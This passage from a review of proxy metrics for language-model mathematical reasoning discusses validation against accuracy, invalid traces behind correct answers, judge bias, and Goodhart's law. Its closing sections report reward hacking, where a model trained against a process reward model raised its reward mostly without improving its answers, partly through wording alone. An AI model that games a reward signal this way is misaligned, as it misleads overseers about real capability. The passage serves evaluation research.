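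- Its confidence interval should come from resampling models as well as problems. If models fall into families, whole families should enter or leave the sample together. With only five families there are just 126 different samples, so the interval will be rough, and the report should say so.
- It should recalculate the correlation without each model and each family in turn, and give the lowest and highest results. For TFA on the 522 Putnam problems, leaving out single models gives a range from 0.24 to 0.57.
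- It should give both Pearson's and a rank correlation, and use a test for dependent correlations before calling one metric better than another.
- It should report across-model and within-model correlations separately. The across-model correlation should compare models on the same problems. The within-model one should compare several answers to the same question, with a separate result for each model.

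## Whether final-answer accuracy is the right target

Testing a reasoning proxy against accuracy is somewhat circular. Gulati and colleagues wanted a proxy because accuracy doesn't penalise lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, reveal faulty derivations or distinguish the better of two correct proofs. They then judged each candidate metric by how well it agreed with accuracy. A proxy that agreed perfectly would repeat all of accuracy's mistakes, and where a program can check the answers, its only use would be to save computing time.

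TFA's imperfect correlation with final-answer accuracy (0.66) may mean that TFA is a noisy measure of ability, or that it responds to weaknesses in reasoning that accuracy misses. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

It also leaves the proxy's relation to reasoning quality wide open. Let $r_{PA}$ be the proxy's correlation with accuracy across models, and $r_{AQ}$ the correlation of accuracy with quality. The proxy's correlation with quality must then lie in the range

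$$r_{PA}\,r_{AQ} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{PA}^2)(1-r_{AQ}^2)}$$

If the correlation between accuracy and reasoning quality is 0.9, a proxy that correlates at 0.66 with accuracy could correlate with quality anywhere from 0.27 to 0.92. If it is 0.7, the range is −0.07 to 1.00. The ends of these ranges are unlikely, but only a separate measure of quality can rule them out.

### From checkable answers to proofs

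A defender of these proxies can reply that problems with checkable answers are only used to test the proxy. If TFA tracks accuracy on those problems, researchers can then use it for proofs and other work that no program can grade. This argument relies on the *transfer assumption* that the proxy relates to proof quality in much the same way as it relates to final-answer accuracy.

This may not hold for TFA, because a proof usually allows more routes than a calculation does, and TFA compares the model with only one of them. Gulati and colleagues say that the Putnam competition's proof problems often test different abilities from its answer problems. They also noticed that o1-preview often reached the correct answer through claims it never justified. A human grader would give such claims little credit. They left a comparison of TFA with expert grades to future work.

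*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) compares answers with proofs but does not test a proxy. Its research-level problems come from mathematicians, who also graded the models' proofs from 0 to 3. Many problems have follow-up questions with short answers. For example, one problem asks for a general formula for counting a certain type of graph, and its follow-ups ask for the count in three particular cases. A model with a computer might get these right without proving anything general. On the 40 questions with both parts, the correlation between answer scores and proof grades was 0.51. Noise in the grades lowers this figure, since two graders gave the same proof the same score only 56% of the time.

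In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check solutions that reached the correct final answer to recent competition problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when solutions also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. A proxy that perfectly matched final-answer accuracy on these problems would not have shown this difference.

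### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured the gap exactly, on problems simple enough for a program to check every step. They used iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school word problems about things like the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The generator records which quantities each step needs. A trace is valid if it

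- defines every quantity before using it
- uses exactly the right inputs in each step
- gets the arithmetic right
- ends with the quantity that the question asks for

Suppose a step should add a manatee's 21 salivary glands to its 18 other organs, but the trace instead adds the number of manatees per marsh, which is also 21. The final answer is still correct, but the checker rejects the trace.

The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

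| Operations needed | Accuracy | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Final-answer accuracy became a worse guide to whether the reasoning was valid as the problems got harder. This matters for TFA because Gulati and colleagues validated it on MATH and then used it on the much harder Putnam problems.

Of the 750 invalid traces behind the 31.6% figure, the checker couldn't parse 352. Another 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities or names. These 384 make up 16% of the correct answers, and they are the worrying cases for step-level metrics because their errors are visible only when one compares the trace with the problem. Lucky answers are also unusually common in iGSM, because all its arithmetic is modulo 23 and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

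In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening of every training trace, about a fifth of its tokens, into an unreadable block. The model trained on these traces was right on 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces, but none of its traces was valid. Any proxy that agreed with accuracy would have to score the two models about equally. Nobody would train a real model this way, and the researchers warn against extrapolating from their small models to frontier systems.

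The best evidence for frontier systems comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with the correct answer, 24 contained an error. In 22 of these, the error was in an abandoned or repaired attempt, a side remark, or a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is attached to the bridge. The model argued from the amplitude instead of the frequency and happened to be right.

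The share of correct answers with bad reasoning was 16% if harmless mistakes are counted and 1% if they are not. On these problems, accuracy is therefore a much better proxy for a metric that measures whether the argument holds than for one that penalises every false statement. However, the labellers knew the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook.

In 2024, Xia, Li and colleagues introduced ReasonEval in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. ReasonEval is a model that classifies each step of a solution as useful, correct but unhelpful, or wrong. They applied it to ten language models on MATH and estimated the share of correct answers whose solutions had a wrong step. The share was higher for older models. It fell from 41% for the least accurate model to about 20% as accuracy rose, then levelled off. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 was more accurate than WizardMath-70B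 (31.0% against 18.7%), but their estimated shares were almost the same (16.7% and 16.5%).

Across all ten models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of flawed solutions is −0.80. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to step quality over the whole range of models, but not among the better ones. Even if the correlation between accuracy and quality were 0.80, TFA's correlation with quality could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98.

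Do and colleagues looked at about 50 solutions to grade-school problems that contained at least one wrong step. Of those in which every step was still relevant and followed from the ones before, 52% reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that a coherence metric could agree with final-answer accuracy partly by giving high scores to coherent solutions that contain wrong steps.

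### The steps that change the answer

Most step-level metrics treat the text of a step as evidence of what the step contributed. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by measuring each step's effect on the answer. They cut a trace off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. If $V_t$ is that share before step $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ the share after it, the importance of the step is

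$$V_{t+1} - V_t$$

They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the share by more than 0.1.

In one trace, two steps considered whether an earlier mistake had gone unnoticed. One changed nothing, while the other found a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Such steps made up only about 2% of all steps in the main test, which used a small Qwen3 model without its extended thinking mode.

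Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text. Noise in the measurements put a ceiling on the score any model could get. The strongest language model scored one-ninth of this ceiling on one test set and one-sixth on another. Models trained for the task reached about half of the ceiling when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% of it when the answer was right.

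Importance in this sense is different from validity. A necessary step has an importance of zero if the model would almost always write it, because the answer was already likely beforehand. The experiment therefore doesn't show that judges can't find errors. It suggests that an average over all steps mostly describes steps that made no difference to the answer, and that weighting steps by a judge's opinion of their importance probably wouldn't fix this.

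### Style

Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that TFA can underrate models trained to write code or use tools, because it compares each model with one reference solution. They suspect that it also underrates their two Putnam outliers, one of them a version of DeepSeek-Math, because of reinforcement learning.

The published scores support this suspicion. The base version of DeepSeek-Math solved 21 of the 522 Putnam problems, the instruction-tuned version 36 and the reinforcement-learning version 45, but their TFA scores fell in the same order, from 0.779 to 0.750 to 0.740. Across the paper's six pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, TFA fell after tuning in five pairs and stayed the same in the sixth, while accuracy fell in only one. This is probably because further training teaches a model to write answers in its own format, which makes it worse at predicting a solution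 from a competition archive.

Fitted weights can reward a model family's style in the same way. As long as the models that share the style remain accurate, comparing the composite with accuracy won't reveal the mistake. It would show up only when the composite is tested on an accurate model with a different style.

Language-model judges can also be biased when they grade their own work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a 2025 paper, describes a proof grader built on o3 that made serious errors on 28.9% of o3's own solutions and on at most 23.3% of any other model's. Similarly, three of the four judges that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were least accurate on their own proofs.

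Style metrics can even favor failed solutions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rates models on qualities such as how concise and simple their proofs are. Including solutions with a wrong final answer changed the ratings of one model, Step-3.5-Flash, by 142 to 326 points on the Elo scale used in chess, because its failed solutions were shorter and simpler. Restricting the comparison to correct answers removed only part of the distortion across models, and removing the rest required checking the proofs.

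### Other targets

Researchers could validate a proxy against something other than final answers. The alternatives cost more, and each supports a different claim.

| Target | Main cost | What agreement would support |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Collecting correct answers | The proxy predicts which models get answers right |
| Human step labels | Experts read every step | The proxy detects false or irrelevant steps |
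| Expert proof grades | Experts read every proof | The proxy tracks whether whole arguments hold |
| Formal checks | Someone translates the reasoning into a formal language | The proxy tracks whether the formal steps follow |

Final answers are the easiest target to use, but some reference answers are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had a wrong or physically meaningless reference answer.

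PRM800K, the dataset on which Xia and colleagues trained ReasonEval, has about 800,000 *human step labels* on 75,000 solutions. But GPT-4 wrote all of those solutions, so the dataset can't show whether a proxy compares models fairly. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. Whether a solution contains an error is therefore a more reliable target than where the first error occurs.

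Step labels are especially useful when every solution has the correct answer, because a metric can't then succeed by predicting accuracy. Xia and colleagues ran such a test on 159 solutions to MATH problems, 83 of which contained a wrong step. They measured the chance that a metric scores a random sound solution above a random flawed one, so guessing would get 50%. Two ROSCOE metrics got 57.5% and 49.6%, while the best version of ReasonEval got 90.8%. Both of those ROSCOE metrics measure repetition, so their results are weak evidence about the other 16 ROSCOE metrics. Running all 18 on the same solutions would take little effort and would show which of them detect bad mathematics.

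*Expert proof grades* are the most direct target for a proxy meant for proofs. For their corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect in four weeks. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. The main limitation is that only six models wrote the proofs.

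*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows that validation against expert grades is practical. Across 14 models, its automatic proof grader's scores correlate with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Fisher's method gives intervals of 0.88 to 0.99 and 0.79 to 0.98. Unlike TFA's interval, these are narrow enough to be useful even with so few models, because the correlations are so high. The paper still recommends that humans check individual grades. A composite of step-level metrics would have to compete with graders like this one, which are already fairly cheap. Dekoninck and colleagues spent about $118 running GPT-5 as a judge on 292 proofs, and its single-pass verdicts matched the human ones 89.3% of the time.

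Formal checks remove the disagreement between graders, because in a proof language such as Lean, a program accepts or rejects each step. When Dekoninck and colleagues wrote their paper, the best formal prover they considered solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a subset of them. Axiom's prover has since shown that formal systems can solve entire Putnam competitions.

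The remaining difficulty is translating the trace. A model that turns an informal trace into Lean might repair a gap or formalise a slightly different claim, and the checker would accept the result in both cases. *ProofGap* (2026) avoids translating each model's trace by taking individual steps from written solutions, stating each one as a small theorem and asking models to prove it in Lean. This measures whether a model can justify a given step, which is close to what TFA is supposed to measure, but it doesn't grade the model's own reasoning. iGSM's checker does, though only in a rigid format on synthetic problems.

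### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

Overfitting to the models tested happens even if nobody tries to raise the score, and holding out whole model families can reveal it before anyone uses the proxy.

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The proxy might work well on every existing model but fail once a developer trains a model on it. Holding out model families can't detect this in advance, because no existing model was trained to score high on the proxy. A simple average has the same problem, because a developer can train on that too.

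*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a good correlation can hide the problem. The version below uses the paper's frequencies and formula, 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × style, with invented values for quality and style.

| Type of trace | Frequency | Quality | Style | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
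| Polished nonsense | 2% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.82 with quality over traces as they normally occur. But polished nonsense, the rarest and worst type of trace, scores highest, so training hard on the proxy would make that type the most common.

TFA has an obvious weakness, since training a model to predict the reference solutions raises it directly. Gulati and colleagues warn in a footnote against optimising models on a proxy. To simulate a leak of the test problems, they also fine-tuned a model. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on 100 original problems, but only from 12% to 33% on versions with changed numbers or variable names. They don't report TFA after this training, but it probably rose sharply too if the training text included the solutions.

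*Reward Under Attack* (2026) measured the effect of Goodhart's law on process reward models. Training a language model to maximize the reward from one of them, Skywork-1.5B, raised the reward from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. The researchers then rephrased the model's answers without changing the reasoning. In this test, training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from wording.
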